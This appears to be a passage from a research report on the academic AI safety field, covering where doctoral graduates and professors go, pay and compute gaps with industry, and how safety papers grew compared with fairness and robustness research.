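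The objection about publications is also much weaker now that the big conferences accept hundreds of safety papers a year. A candidate who works on interpretability or jailbreaks can have the same kind of publication record as anyone else in machine learning, and letters from well-known people outside the safety community.

Such candidates can also apply for posts in other fields. Someone who studies jailbreaks fits posts in both AI and security, which together accounted for about 290 of the posts advertised for 2026, or half the total. Someone who works on scalable oversight would mostly be limited to the 170 or so in AI. The advantage is smaller for people who want doctoral students, because in 2024 security was the most sought-after area at colleges without doctoral programmes, while AI was the most sought-after at universities that have them.

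The hiring data can't show whether departments discriminate against alignment research. Testing that would require comparing similar candidates who did and didn't call their work alignment, and the association's figures don't separate candidates by subject. The evidence does suggest that the difficulty of getting hired depends on the kind of work. Alignment researchers who run experiments on language models can compete for ordinary AI posts, whatever they call their subject, while those who mainly write theory for future systems probably have far fewer departments to choose from.

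## The pull of AI companies on graduates and professors

About two in three people who finish a doctorate in AI in the United States or Canada take their first job at a company. By contrast, computing departments lost at most about one in 200 tenure-track professors to employers outside academia in 2025. The first figure covers all of AI and the second all of computing. Alignment could differ, because companies run alignment research teams and a department may have only one alignment professor to lose.

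### Where new doctoral graduates go

The best figures come from the Taulbee Survey of computing departments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics on AI, uses the survey to follow graduates who specialised in AI. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* covers graduates in all computing subjects and includes 2025.

| Year of doctorate | AI: to industry | AI: to academia | AI: to government | Industry's share, AI | Industry's share, all computing |
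|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% | – |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% | 63% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% | 60% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% | 55% |
| 2025 | – | – | – | – | 61% |

The government figures and some of the AI percentages were calculated from the report's charts. The AI percentages leave out people who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation. Including them lowers industry's share for 2024 from 65% to 63%.

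Between 2022 and 2024, the number of AI graduates going to companies barely changed, while the number going to universities nearly doubled. Universities took 66 of the 80 additional graduates. Stanford HAI argues that this challenges the idea of a brain drain from universities.

That conclusion may be premature. Industry's share of graduates in all computing subjects also fell until 2024, but a year later it was back at 61%, and academia's share had dropped from 40% to 33%. If AI graduates followed the same pattern, the dip in 2024 was temporary. Industry's 65% share of AI graduates was still well above its level in 2010, when companies and universities hired almost equal numbers.

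An academic job may also be a postdoc rather than a professorship. According to the Computing Research Association, computing departments reported hiring 113 new doctoral graduates in 2025, 57 of them as postdocs. The survey records only the first job, so someone who takes a postdoc and joins Google DeepMind two years later still counts as having gone into academia.

#### Missing graduates

In 2025, 2,093 people earned computing doctorates in the United States, and departments didn't know what had happened to 578 of them. According to the Computing Research Association, 61.7% of the rest went into industry. The share for all graduates would be 45% if none of the 578 went into industry and 72% if all of them did. The true figure is probably above 61.7%, because departments can more easily keep track of graduates who stay in academia and keep publishing.

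Some departments don't answer the survey at all. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) puts the average response rate at 73% of American institutions.

The AI figures also use a narrow definition of an AI doctorate. They cover 459 people in 2024, whereas Stanford HAI counts about 6,000 American doctorates that year in subjects related to AI software, including computer programming and applied mathematics. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) uses a similarly wide definition and counts 4,854 AI-relevant doctorates in mathematics and computer science in 2022. It reports that 70% of such graduates took private-sector jobs in 2023, close to the 72% in the table. The definition therefore seems to affect the number of graduates much more than the share who join companies.

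Neither source covers universities in Britain, continental Europe or China. Canadian figures are small but suggest that graduates there are drawn abroad as well as into industry. Of 73 people with Canadian computing doctorates and a known location in 2025, 21 went to the United States. This matters for alignment because Toronto has several of the field's better-known professors.

### Graduates from safety groups

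If safety students made the same choices as other AI students, about two thirds would go into industry. There are reasons to expect either a higher or a lower share.

Safety students have more places to go outside industry and academia than most AI students. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute hire them, and so do non-profit research organisations. The Taulbee Survey has no separate category for non-profits, so a department might count a graduate who joined one as "industry" or "other". Some students also have a financial reason to avoid the big AI companies. Some Buterin fellows, for example, would have to give away half their pay if they joined one.

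A student who wants to work on alignment can join a company without changing subject, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all employ people to do alignment research. A graduate in theoretical computer science, by contrast, might have to give up theory to work at a company. For some safety students, a company job may be the best way to continue their thesis work.

But not everyone who goes into industry joins a safety team. A graduate who wrote a thesis on interpretability could take a job making a chatbot cheaper to run. The Taulbee Survey would record the same outcome for that graduate as for one who joined an alignment team, although only the second would still be an alignment researcher.

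Alumni pages could help separate these cases, since many research groups list former students and their current employers. But the numbers would be small. Suppose four groups had 25 graduates between them and 65% had gone into industry. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 84%, which is too wide to show whether safety students differ from other AI students. If the groups had lost touch with another five graduates, the range would be wider still. Alumni pages are also likely to show current jobs rather than first ones, and a group may be quicker to update the entry of someone who became a professor at a famous university.

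Such a count would also need to include people who left before finishing their doctorates. Collin Burns, one of the doctoral fellows funded by Open Philanthropy, left Berkeley for OpenAI without finishing his. The Taulbee destination figures cover only people who received doctorates, so they miss students like Burns. If companies often recruit safety students partway through, the share of graduates going into industry will understate the companies' pull.

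### Professors who leave

Professors leave for companies much less often than new graduates do. The Computing Research Association received reports of 267 faculty departures in 2025 from 98 departments:

| Reason | Departures |
|---|---|
| Retired | 105 |
| Took an academic job elsewhere | 101 |
| Took a non-academic job | 20 |
| Switched to part-time | 11 |
| Died | 5 |
| Other or unknown | 25 |

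The 20 who took non-academic jobs may include lecturers and researchers off the tenure track. Stanford HAI counts 4,220 tenure-track professors in North American computing departments in 2024–25. Even if all 20 were on the tenure track, departments would have lost about 0.5% of their tenure-track professors in a year, though the two counts cover slightly different sets of departments.

At that rate, about one of the roughly 190 alignment and safety professors in the middle estimate would leave for a job outside academia each year. Companies presumably want AI professors more than professors of database theory, for example, so the rate in AI should be higher. If it were five times as high, about five would leave each year, enough to cancel out much of the new hiring.

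The same departments also reported hiring 55 people from industry in 2025, almost three times the number who left for non-academic jobs. But most of those hires were off the tenure track, so they did not replace departing professors one for one.

#### Leave and joint posts

Counts of departures can miss professors who keep their university post while working for a company. Samuel Bowman went to work on alignment at Anthropic while on leave from New York University, where his group closed in 2024. His leave may be why he is still on the Future of Life Institute's list.

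Other professors have kept closer ties to their universities. David Duvenaud worked on alignment at Anthropic for a while, then returned to the University of Toronto. His colleague Roger Grosse has done research at Anthropic while remaining a professor. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, known for his work on adversarial attacks, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and kept his university job.

A headcount would normally still include all four as professors, even though Bowman's group closed while the other three stayed at or returned to their universities. That difference matters a lot to a prospective doctoral student. The share of working time each professor has left for supervising students would be a better measure, but departments don't normally publish it.

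These cases involve well-known researchers at well-known universities, so they can't show how common such arrangements are. A professor who consults for a company one day a week would be much harder to find.

#### What happens to students

Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied AI professors who left universities between 2004 and 2018. They found that students from the affected universities later founded fewer AI startups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant when the departing professors had tenure, came from top universities or worked on deep learning, the family of methods behind today's chatbots.

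A correlation could have another cause, such as a decline in a city's economy that drives out professors and discourages startups at the same time. Gofman and Jin looked for such shocks to cities and universities and found they were unlikely to explain the results. They think the explanation that best fits the results is that departures left founders with less knowledge of AI.

Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, an article about the research, adds that the effect was largest for doctoral students. It was also strongest when the professors had left before the students enrolled. This fits the knowledge explanation, because students who had taken a professor's courses would have learned something before the professor left.

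The study measured startups, not research, so it gives only indirect evidence about alignment. But if departures harm students mainly by removing knowledge that no one else in the department can teach, alignment students could be especially affected. A large department can lose one of its eight machine learning professors and still teach the subject, but many universities have only one professor on the Future of Life Institute's list, and losing that person could leave no one to teach alignment.

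#### Who moves to companies

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) traces researchers' careers through the employers listed on their papers. It uses 786,118 AI papers published between 2000 and 2020 by more than 1.1 million authors. Only 294,000 of these authors had more than one paper in the data, so most of the analysis covers only people whose work could be followed over five years.

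One study found a growing net flow of researchers from universities to industry, especially from elite institutions to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. About 10% of the researchers in the analysis moved. A survival analysis of each academic's chance of moving in a given year showed that the chance was higher for those who worked on deep learning and for those whose papers had more impact.

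To measure how moving affected a researcher's influence, the team matched each person who moved with one who stayed and had the same main field, similar publication and citation rates, and the same number of years in the data. The team gave the person who stayed an artificial moving date to compare the two before and after. Researchers who joined companies gained citations at first, but the gain shrank the longer they remained in industry.

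Matching on past citations can't remove every difference. A researcher with an exciting unpublished result may be more likely to get a company offer. In that case, some of the initial rise in citations would have happened even at a university.

The data in both studies end before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so their rates shouldn't be applied to today's market. The finding about who moves is more likely to still hold. Many alignment researchers now run experiments on large language models, so they work in the part of the field that companies were already recruiting from most heavily.

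### Why researchers move

#### Pay

The pay gap between an ordinary computer science job and a professorship is smaller than many people assume. *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* (Ngo, 2026) reports a survey by the US National Association of Colleges and Employers, in which the average projected salary for computer science doctoral graduates is $121,667 in 2026. That is 4.2% less than the year before, when it fell by 9.2%.

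The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries* has the American university figures for 2025, all for nine months' work:

| Post | Median salary |
|---|---|
| Newly hired postdoc | $63,004 |
| Newly hired assistant professor | $128,000 |
| All assistant professors | $131,032 |
| All full professors | $203,943 |

A new assistant professor therefore earns slightly more in nine months than the average salary projected for a graduate, and can often add summer pay from a grant. But few graduates can become professors immediately. The usual academic alternative is a postdoc, which pays about $84,000 even when scaled up to 12 months, or 69% of the projected salary. Someone who spends three years as a postdoc gives up more than $110,000 at these rates, with no guarantee of a professorship afterwards.

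Fortune describes the biggest AI companies as courting AI graduates with huge pay packages. Average pay across all computer science doctorates barely reflects these offers. Salary figures may also leave out company stock, which can become worth more than the salary if the company does well.

Pay should therefore most strongly attract alignment researchers whose skills an AI company can also use for other work. Someone who trains language models to be honest could also train them to write better code. A researcher on the mathematical theory of agents has fewer such options, so they probably give up less pay by staying at a university.

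#### Computing power

Training and testing large models takes more computing power than most professors can buy. Jurowetzki and colleagues list access to data and infrastructure among the possible reasons researchers move to industry. But they had no salary data, so they couldn't say how many people moved for better equipment and how many for better pay.

The budgets of two safety programmes give some idea of the shortage. MATS offers each fellow $8,000 a month for computing, while a doctoral student on a Buterin fellowship gets $10,000 a year for all research expenses, which equals just over five weeks of a MATS fellow's computing budget.

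Some alignment research needs less than this. A small model may be enough to test a theory of how chatbots learn to flatter their users, and several companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The shortage matters most when a problem appears only in the largest models, or when an experiment requires training a large model several times.

#### Access to models and data

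Company researchers can use some information that outsiders can't buy. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* lists four kinds that outsiders generally lack: users' conversations with a deployed model, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust the model after its initial training, and the company's internal test results.

For example, a doctoral student could send a chatbot a thousand invented prompts to test whether it flatters people. A company researcher could also check how often it flatters real users, whether those users complained, and which training data might have caused the behaviour. The student's result could still be correct, but it would be harder to tell whether it mattered in practice.

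Partnerships between companies and universities can provide some access, but *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* warns that they typically come with tight restrictions, including that the company must approve work before publication. An academic who joins one gets better data but gives up part of the independence that makes an outside study valuable.

#### Speed

A company's safety team can study a model before its release and suggest a change to the next round of training. A professor usually has to wait until the model is public, and may also need to win a grant and recruit a student before starting. By the time a conference accepts the professor's paper, the company may have replaced the model.

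This is a good reason to join a company for someone who wants to fix faults in current systems. It matters less for research on problems that many models share. Commercial deadlines can also hinder long projects, and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* describes research teams that have become more closely tied to product teams. A tenured professor is better placed to spend five years on one difficult question.

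#### Freedom to publish

Companies have used the freedom to publish to attract academics. Jurowetzki and colleagues point out that the chance to do basic research and earn academic esteem helps a company hire talented people who might otherwise stay at a university.

That freedom has limits. The study's main example is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team and left in December 2020 after a disagreement with senior managers over a paper on the risks of large language models. The study describes her as dismissed, while Google said she had resigned. Almost 7,000 people signed a letter supporting her, including 2,695 Google employees. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

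*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* also reports that companies increasingly keep research findings internal. This could discourage people who want an academic career later from joining a company, because university hiring committees can't judge alignment work that a candidate wasn't allowed to publish, even if other companies might value it.

#### What students prefer

Figures on first jobs record the jobs graduates took, which were not always the ones they wanted. Some who joined companies would have preferred a professorship but saw little chance of one. Others may have taken a postdoc because companies were hiring less.

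A survey that asked doctoral students to choose between specific offers would separate these reasons better. It could ask whether they would take a professorship over a company job at twice the salary, and whether more computing power at the university would change their answer. Jurowetzki and colleagues cite Roach and Sauermann's earlier work on students' "taste for science", the idea that people who care less about academic research are more likely to choose industry. That idea fits alignment poorly, since a student could care a great deal about the research and still think a company was the best place to do it.

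In the Taulbee Survey, departments with unfilled posts most often said the reason was that candidates had turned down their offers. The figures don't separate candidates who chose a company from those who chose another university, so they are only weak evidence of candidates' preferences.

### What universities lose and what companies add

Critics of the brain drain worry that universities lose both supervisors and independent experts. A company researcher can advise a student on a project but normally can't admit students to a doctorate or award the degree. The median computing programme awarded about 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association. So a professor who leaves 20 years before retirement might otherwise have supervised about nine more students to a doctorate, although some of those students would find another supervisor.

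The argument about independence applies even if company researchers are honest. A company may assign its staff to problems that affect its products, or decide not to publish a result that could scare customers or attract a lawsuit. If most experts work for the companies that build AI, governments and journalists will have few people to ask for a second opinion.

Others argue that a researcher's work matters more than their employer. Company safety teams can study the most capable models and influence how they are built, so a professor who joins one may contribute more to alignment than they did at a university. Company researchers also mentor people in programmes such as MATS and write papers with university students.

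Authorship data can test parts of both arguments. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities, using papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025.

| Measure | Five companies | Six universities |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on safety and reliability | 383 | 795 |
| All generative AI papers, divided by author share | 1,527 | 3,578 |
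| Citations of all generative AI papers | 119,845 | 78,858 |
| Citations per paper (arithmetic) | 78 | 22 |

The companies produced about a third of the safety papers but just over a quarter of the generative AI papers, so safety made up a larger share of their published research than of the universities'. This is some evidence that professors who join companies do not always move into product work, although it covers only research that the companies chose to publish.

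The comparison exaggerates the companies' share of all safety research, because it includes most of the leading companies but only six universities. Most safety papers at the three big machine learning conferences come from people outside the main safety organisations and their funders. Universities as a whole still produce a great deal of safety research.

#### Influence and topics

Companies have a clearer lead in influence. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had far more citations for their safety papers than any of the six universities did. Other researchers evidently use company research, which supports the claim that it is relevant.

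Citations are an imperfect measure of relevance, however. Other researchers have to cite a company's paper if they use its model or training method, even if the paper contributes little to safety. The matched comparison by Jurowetzki and colleagues also suggests that researchers gain citations when they move to a company. Part of the companies' lead may therefore come from their resources and reputation rather than a better choice of problems.

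The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while work on ethics and bias became almost entirely academic. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with several problems that arise once people use a system, such as persuasion, misinformation and errors in medical or financial advice.

A move to a company probably takes less research away from alignment, in the strict sense, than from fairness, because alignment researchers can expect to find colleagues and demand for their work there. The loss of teaching and independent judgement is the same in both fields.

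#### Writing papers together

Companies and universities also co-write many papers. When *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* divided credit for each paper according to each institution's share of its authors, the companies' total for generative AI fell by 29%, from 2,157 papers to 1,527, and the universities' total fell by 41%. Roughly 29% of the credit for the companies' papers therefore belonged to people outside those companies, although some of them will have worked at other companies rather than universities.

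Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, measured joint work more directly by extracting authors' employers from 20,549 papers at AAAI and IJCAI, two large AI conferences, between 2010 and 2023. Of these, 1,919 papers (9%) had authors from both a company and an academic institution. Most of these joint papers had an academic as first author, the person who in computer science has usually done most of the work.

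This fits the claim that companies help train students, because the first author of such a paper may well be a doctoral student on an internship. But the share of joint papers peaked around 2020 or 2021 and then declined, so collaboration didn't grow steadily as companies became more important.

The study is also a poor guide to the companies that alignment researchers usually join. Microsoft Research Asia had 612 joint papers and Alibaba had 544, compared with 57 for Google. Eight of the ten academic institutions with the most joint papers were in China, the country that the lists of safety professors cover worst. The papers covered all of AI, so the joint share in safety could be much higher or lower than 9%.

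Joint papers can't replace a supervisor. A company researcher might help a student for three months and then move to another project, while a professor has to find funding for the student and supervise the thesis until it is finished. The authorship figures are more reassuring about independence, since universities still publish more safety papers than companies do. The main thing university researchers lack is the data to check what companies report about their own systems, and a professor who turns down a company's offer still won't have it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* therefore recommends giving outside researchers structured access to data from deployed systems, with legal protection for companies that provide it.

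## Growth compared with fairness and robustness research

In 2020 the main AI conferences accepted nearly four papers on fairness for every paper on safety. By 2025 they were accepting more than twice as many papers on safety as on fairness. Research on robustness seems to have grown more slowly than either, though the evidence for that is weaker.

The conference figures come from *Whose Safety?*, in which Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro classified 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025. They covered ten conferences, four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on ethics and society.

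| Papers at the ten conferences | 2020 | 2025 | Growth per year (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 107% |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 31% |
| Fairness, as part of ethics | About 130 | About 490 | 31% |
| All papers at FAccT, a fairness conference | 70 | 206 | 24% |
| All subjects | 6,946 | 20,160 | 24% |

The fairness row is an estimate. Fairness and discrimination made up 42% of the ethics papers over the six years, and their share stayed near 40% throughout. Privacy was next, at 23%.

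Ethics research stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of accepted papers, so most of its growth came from the conferences getting bigger. Safety research had its largest proportional increase between 2023 and 2024, from 160 papers to 580. It probably overtook fairness research that year, which had between 290 and 410 papers if its share of ethics papers stayed the same. Safety overtook ethics as a whole in 2025.

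### How much of the growth depends on the classification

Silva and Oduro classified the papers in two stages. They first used a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, and general machine learning. Doubtful cases went into ethics or safety, because the second stage could remove mistakes. The first stage kept 5,202 ethics papers and 3,172 safety papers.

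A later version of the model then rated how central ethics or safety was to each of these papers. Removing those that treated it as a side note left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

To check the labels, they ran both stages again on samples of papers with Gemma 4, a model from a different family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage, and 85% of the time on whether the topic was central. The second figure is less impressive than it looks. Most papers pass that test, so two models would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this, where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance:

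κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The first stage scored 0.89 and the second 0.46, which implies that chance alone would produce about 72% agreement. One of the two researchers then read the 34 sampled papers on which the models disagreed about centrality, and agreed with the original label on 29. This check would have missed papers that both models got wrong.

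The second stage greatly increases the measured growth rate. Silva and Oduro report that it lowers the safety share by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points in each year, and they take the steady gap as evidence that the growth is real. But this gap has a much larger proportional effect on the 0.5% share in 2020 than on the 6.4% share in 2025. Without the second stage, the share would have been about 2% to 2.5% in 2020 and about 8% in 2025. The number of safety papers would have grown roughly tenfold, or about 60% a year, instead of 38-fold (own arithmetic). Safety would still have grown about twice as fast as ethics.

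The definition of safety is also deliberately narrow. It covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Silva and Oduro chose it because AI companies use much the same definition in their own safety policies. Several subjects could go into more than one class, so they set rules for them:

| Subject | Counts as safety | Counts as something else |
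|---|---|---|
| Hostile inputs | Attacks on language models or agents | Attacks on narrow vision models (reliability) |
| Social bias in language models | Work that treats bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models | Other work on bias (ethics) |
| Privacy | Attacks that extract training data from a language model | Training methods that protect privacy (ethics) |
| Explaining models | General insight into how models represent things or reason | Explanations for the people a decision affects (ethics) |

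The AI Safety Research Tracker found a similar share for 2025, 6.1% at three conferences. Both teams used DeepSeek models and almost the same four classes, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if their methods differed more.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted papers on responsible AI, a broader category than safety. It found 992 at leading conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a rise of 286 papers, or 28.8%. Silva and Oduro found a rise of 420 papers on safety alone, so the two counts evidently cover different papers, and subtracting one from the other wouldn't give a figure for fairness.

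### What safety research leaves out

Silva and Oduro made their count to test an argument about whose harm researchers in the field take seriously. They draw on Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican theorist who argues that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he represented all of humanity. They expected safety researchers to measure models more than people and to leave racial harm to ethics researchers, and they specified which results would contradict this.

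| Share of papers | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Include a study of human behaviour or judgement | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the definition of safety partly explains this, because a paper on racist chatbot answers would normally be classed as ethics.

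The wording of the abstracts is better evidence, because it was recorded separately from the class. Only three of the 254 papers that focus on race describe the harm in the language of safety. Some of the others study harm caused by safety measures, such as toxicity classifiers that disadvantage speakers of African American English.

Similarly, most company safety policies set thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control but not for discrimination. Silva and Oduro name NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions.

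They attribute the omission to the safety movement's intellectual roots, citing work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that connects the movement to eugenics. A count of abstracts can't test that claim. A simpler explanation for the lack of studies with people may be that most safety papers come from machine learning researchers, who seldom run such studies on any subject.

Safety papers at these conferences also rarely cover the dangers the field is best known for. Only 28 cover control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. The study leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, so the true total is certainly higher.

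At the big conferences, the share of safety papers on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of AI agents, fell from 18% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of these papers hardly grew, from about six to eight.

### Papers on robustness

Robustness needs a separate source because Silva and Oduro group most of it with explainability. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher known for breaking defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model fail), kept a running list of preprints on the subject. He put the list at more than 1,000 papers on a page last updated in November 2019 (Carlini, 2018).

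Carlini's list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at the university has continued the list with software trained on the original entries. The continuation has 2,806 papers from 15 September 2025 to 1 September 2026, or about 2,900 a year.

Carlini's list had gained at most 2,200 papers a year on average since November 2019, so the latest year was only about a third above average. If output grew at a constant rate, these numbers fit growth of about 9% a year (own arithmetic). If it had grown 31% a year, as ethics papers did, the continuation would have about 4,700 entries instead of 2,806.

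The change from one list to the other makes this estimate uncertain. The software scores each paper on how well it fits the original list and includes those with at least 40%. If it misses a fifth of the papers that belong there, growth would be about 17% a year, still well below the rate for ethics. Robustness research may also have grown quickly until about 2023 and then levelled off, which a single average rate would hide. The count for August 2026 was 226 papers, slightly below the monthly average of 244, so there is no sign of a recent acceleration.

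The cut-off matters most for papers on language models. Judging by their titles, only about five of the 40 papers from August 2026 scoring at least 90% are about language models, compared with about ten of the 25 scoring 60% to 69%. Most of the other papers scoring at least 90% are about older targets such as image classifiers and malware detectors. A stricter cut-off would therefore make robustness look more separate from safety than it is.

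SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, is another possible source. Its 2026 meeting in Munich was the fourth, according to IEEE, the engineering association behind it. It covers fairness, privacy and interpretability as well as attacks and defences, so not all of its papers are about robustness.

SaTML is also small. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* covers 130 SaTML papers from at most three meetings up to 2025, while FAccT had 206 papers in 2025 alone. The 2025 SaTML proceedings have 1,026 pages (IEEE, 2025), or about 50 papers if each has 20 pages. Neither SaTML figure gives a growth rate, and most robustness researchers publish at larger conferences.

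### How many robustness researchers became safety researchers

Robustness researchers say their field has moved to language models. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Carlini co-wrote, compares the old problems with the new ones. Attackers used to have a precise goal, such as making a classifier mislabel an image while changing each pixel by at most eight brightness levels out of 255, and anyone could measure success by checking the labels.

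With a chatbot, the attacker can type anything, and someone has to decide whether the answer is harmful. Researchers often leave that decision to another language model, which can make mistakes or be manipulated by an attack itself. Rando and colleagues argue that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and they warn that another decade of work may bring little progress.

A professor who moves from images to chatbots changes the substance of the research, because the target, the rules of the attack and the test of success are all different. But the professor's experience with attacks and defences is still useful, and students can start on the new subject without a new supervisor or a new grant.

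The vocabulary of the two areas has also merged. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), "robustness" means a language model's ability to stay aligned and safe when someone attacks it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses "adversarial alignment" for nearly the same property. A reader sorting by title might count the first paper as robustness research and the second as alignment research.

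Under the rules in *Whose Safety?*, a researcher who studies hostile inputs adds to the measured growth of safety research by switching from image classifiers to chatbots, even though the topic is the same.

Red-teaming, adversarial robustness and safeguards are the safety subjects closest to older robustness work, and they account for 673 of the 2,182 safety papers (31%). That share is a reasonable guide to how much safety research could have come directly from robustness, although some of these papers are by people who never worked on robustness, and some robustness researchers will have moved to other safety subjects.

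A stricter test removes everything that Silva and Oduro group with robustness, including all the work on alignment training. The remaining papers still grow 18-fold, from about 28 to 513, compared with less than fourfold for ethics. Former robustness researchers therefore can't account for most of safety's faster growth.

Some of the growth may also come from explainability research. Silva and Oduro count 761 papers on interpretability, the largest subject in safety, and some interpretability researchers would once have called their field explainable AI. Also removing interpretability leaves about nine papers in 2020 and 96 in 2025, mainly on theory, governance and the supervision of AI systems. Nine papers are too few for a reliable growth rate.

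Researchers may also be giving safety more prominence in describing their work. Judging by the gap between the two stages, safety was a central aim of under a quarter of the 2020 papers initially labelled as safety, compared with more than three quarters of those from 2025 (own arithmetic). Some researchers may have rewritten their introductions while doing much the same work, and others may have changed their goals.

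Tracking authors by name would help to separate these explanations. One could check what everyone who published on adversarial images before 2022 published later. If most now work only on language models, they have switched topics. If their old and new papers use the same methods on the same kinds of model, they have mostly just relabeled their work. None of the studies here did this, so the number of professors who switched is unknown.

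### Authors who work on safety, ethics or both

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied who writes papers with whom in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Their collection of 6,442 papers has 4,564 authors with at least two papers each:

| Papers are about | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 1,233 | 27% |
| Ethics only | 1,003 | 22% |
| Both | 2,328 | 51% |

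They sorted papers by counting keywords from a safety list and an ethics list, then combined each author's papers. Someone with nine papers on fairness and one on jailbreaks therefore counts as working on both. People with many papers are more likely to be in this mixed group, and professors, who publish with several students at once, probably make up a large part of it.

Roytburg and Miller also report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within a camp, which seems inconsistent with half the authors working on both. The separate figures for each camp help explain this. Of the collaborations that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% are with another safety researcher, and the corresponding figure for ethics researchers is 68.2%. So for every 100 collaborations between the camps, there are about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. The share within a camp is then (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 +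 100) = 83.1%, which matches the published figure.

The calculation has no mixed group, so it must have either excluded the 2,328 mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. If it excluded them, the figure shows only that specialists mostly work with other specialists in their own area, and it doesn't cover the half of repeat authors who have papers in both areas.

Other evidence of a divide is modest. Roytburg and Miller could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author through five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random.

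The safety-only group is also broader than its name suggests. Roytburg and Miller include robustness and most explainability work, so a specialist in adversarial images can be in it. When Silva and Oduro compared the two datasets, they classified only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's matching safety papers as safety, with another 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. The two classifications agreed on 81% of ethics papers.

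On the other hand, the collection lacks the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, which weren't yet in the database that Roytburg and Miller used. Those two conferences published 43% of the 2025 papers in *Whose Safety?*, and 59% of its safety papers are from 2025. The author count therefore misses many people who entered safety research that year.

Under the same assumptions as the earlier estimate from conference papers, these numbers would give roughly 120 to 240 professors who publish only on ethics, 150 to 300 who publish only on safety in the broad sense, and 280 to 560 who publish on both.

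The ethics figure is probably too low, because companies publish little on ethics and more of its authors must be at universities. Fairness specialists would be only part of that group, perhaps 50 to 100 if fairness's share of ethics authors matches its share of ethics papers. These are totals for 2020 to 2025, so they can't show whether the number of fairness professors or safety professors grew faster.

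### Posts, conferences and company teams

Nobody appears to count fairness professorships, and the Taulbee Survey is no more useful for fairness than for safety. Fairness at least had a shared entry in Wills's list of advertised subjects, so in autumn 2023 departments were probably more likely to ask for fairness by name than for safety. The entry doesn't show how many posts went to fairness researchers.

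Doctoral programmes often mix the areas too. The centre at King's and Imperial has students in both fairness and alignment, so its growth wouldn't favour either area.

Fairness research has much better-established conferences than alignment research. FAccT, which first met in 2018, grew from 74 papers in 2021 to 206 in 2025, though it fell from 174 in 2022 to 144 in 2023. AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, grew from 68 papers in 2020 to 238 in 2025. EAAMO, the smallest of the three, fell from 38 papers in 2023 to 15 in 2025.

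As the field has grown, these conferences' share of ethics papers has fallen from 40% in 2020–2022 to 32% in 2023–2025, according to Silva and Oduro. Safety researchers published 97% of their papers at the general machine learning and language conferences. Publishing there probably helps them on the job market, but specialist conferences are better at bringing law, sociology and computer science together, which matters more for fairness.

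Companies have cut several ethics teams. Twitter dismissed almost all of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022, and Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in early 2023. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year but moved most of its members to work on generative AI. OpenAI also dissolved a safety team, Superalignment, in 2024.

Other company jobs connected with fairness have increased. Stanford HAI reports that AI governance roles grew by 17% in 2025 and that the share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. Many governance roles presumably involve checking that a company follows its own policies and the law, so they may suit some fairness graduates, but few are probably research jobs.

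### The three areas at the same age

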